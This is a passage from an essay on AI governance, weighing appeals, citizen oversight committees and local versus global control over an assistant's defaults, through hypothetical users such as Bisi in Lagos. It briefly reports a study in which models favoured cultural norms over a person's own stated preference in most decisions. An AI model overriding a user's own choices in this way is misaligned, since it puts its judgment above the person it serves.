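After deliberating, 81.9% of participants in Taiwan wanted an easy way to report content or appeal against reports, and 79.4% wanted an independent group of citizens to oversee fact-checking. These results don't show whether appeals work.

People can't appeal against something they haven't noticed, such as a swapped letter or the slightly worse price comparison that Daniel might get. Appeals also favour people with time, confidence and the right language. If a company revises its rules in response to complaints, and most complaints come from well-educated English speakers, a remedy for paternalism will make the assistant more parochial. Giving affected groups seats on a committee could correct this, but committees have limited time. In Beltoft and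 colleagues' simulation, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end even when every citizen was honest.

### Local majorities and distant makers

Suppose a residents' association in Lagos runs its own assistant, and its members vote 70 to 30 that it should urge young people to consult their elders before moving abroad. Bisi gets the same advice as before, but the vote makes it harder to dismiss as a foreign company's guess about Nigerians. Models may already favor cultural norms over a person's own preference. When the two conflicted in *Whose Norms?* (2026), models allowed the preference in between 2.7% and 35.2% of decisions, depending on the country.

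Bisi could use another assistant, as the solidarity principle intends. This would work for a letter but not for Vestine, who can reach only one clinic. A local assistant also raises a privacy problem that a global one mostly avoids. Tang wants public logs and systems that communities can inspect, but Bisi's uncle may sit on the inspection committee, while staff at a company in San Francisco don't know her father. A local assistant would therefore need the fiduciary duty of confidentiality even more than a global one.

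A contested provision would help Bisi if enough people shared her view. But Beltoft and colleagues treat a provision as contested only when a social group disagrees, not just individuals. She would have to find others like her, and young women who are planning to leave may not want to say so at a public meeting.

With a single global assistant, Bisi would not have to deal with the committee, but the assistant's maker would still make the decision. OpenAI's consultation had roughly one participant for every million people who now use ChatGPT each week. The company admits that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that it might one day offer several. Somebody would then have to decide who gets which. Assigning defaults by country would stereotype people like Bisi, and letting users choose would help only those who know they can.

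One compromise is to let a community decide matters its members share and let each person decide matters that are her own. A town can then vote on how its assistant allocates flats, but not on what it tells Bisi about Toronto. But people disagree about which matters are shared, as Nancy Fraser found when she studied needs. Bisi's parents may think the eldest child's departure is the whole family's business. Beltoft and colleagues would settle some of these disagreements in advance by treating human rights as fixed. That would protect a woman whose neighbours call her husband's violence a private matter, but it wouldn't determine how hard the association's assistant may press Bisi to talk to her parents.
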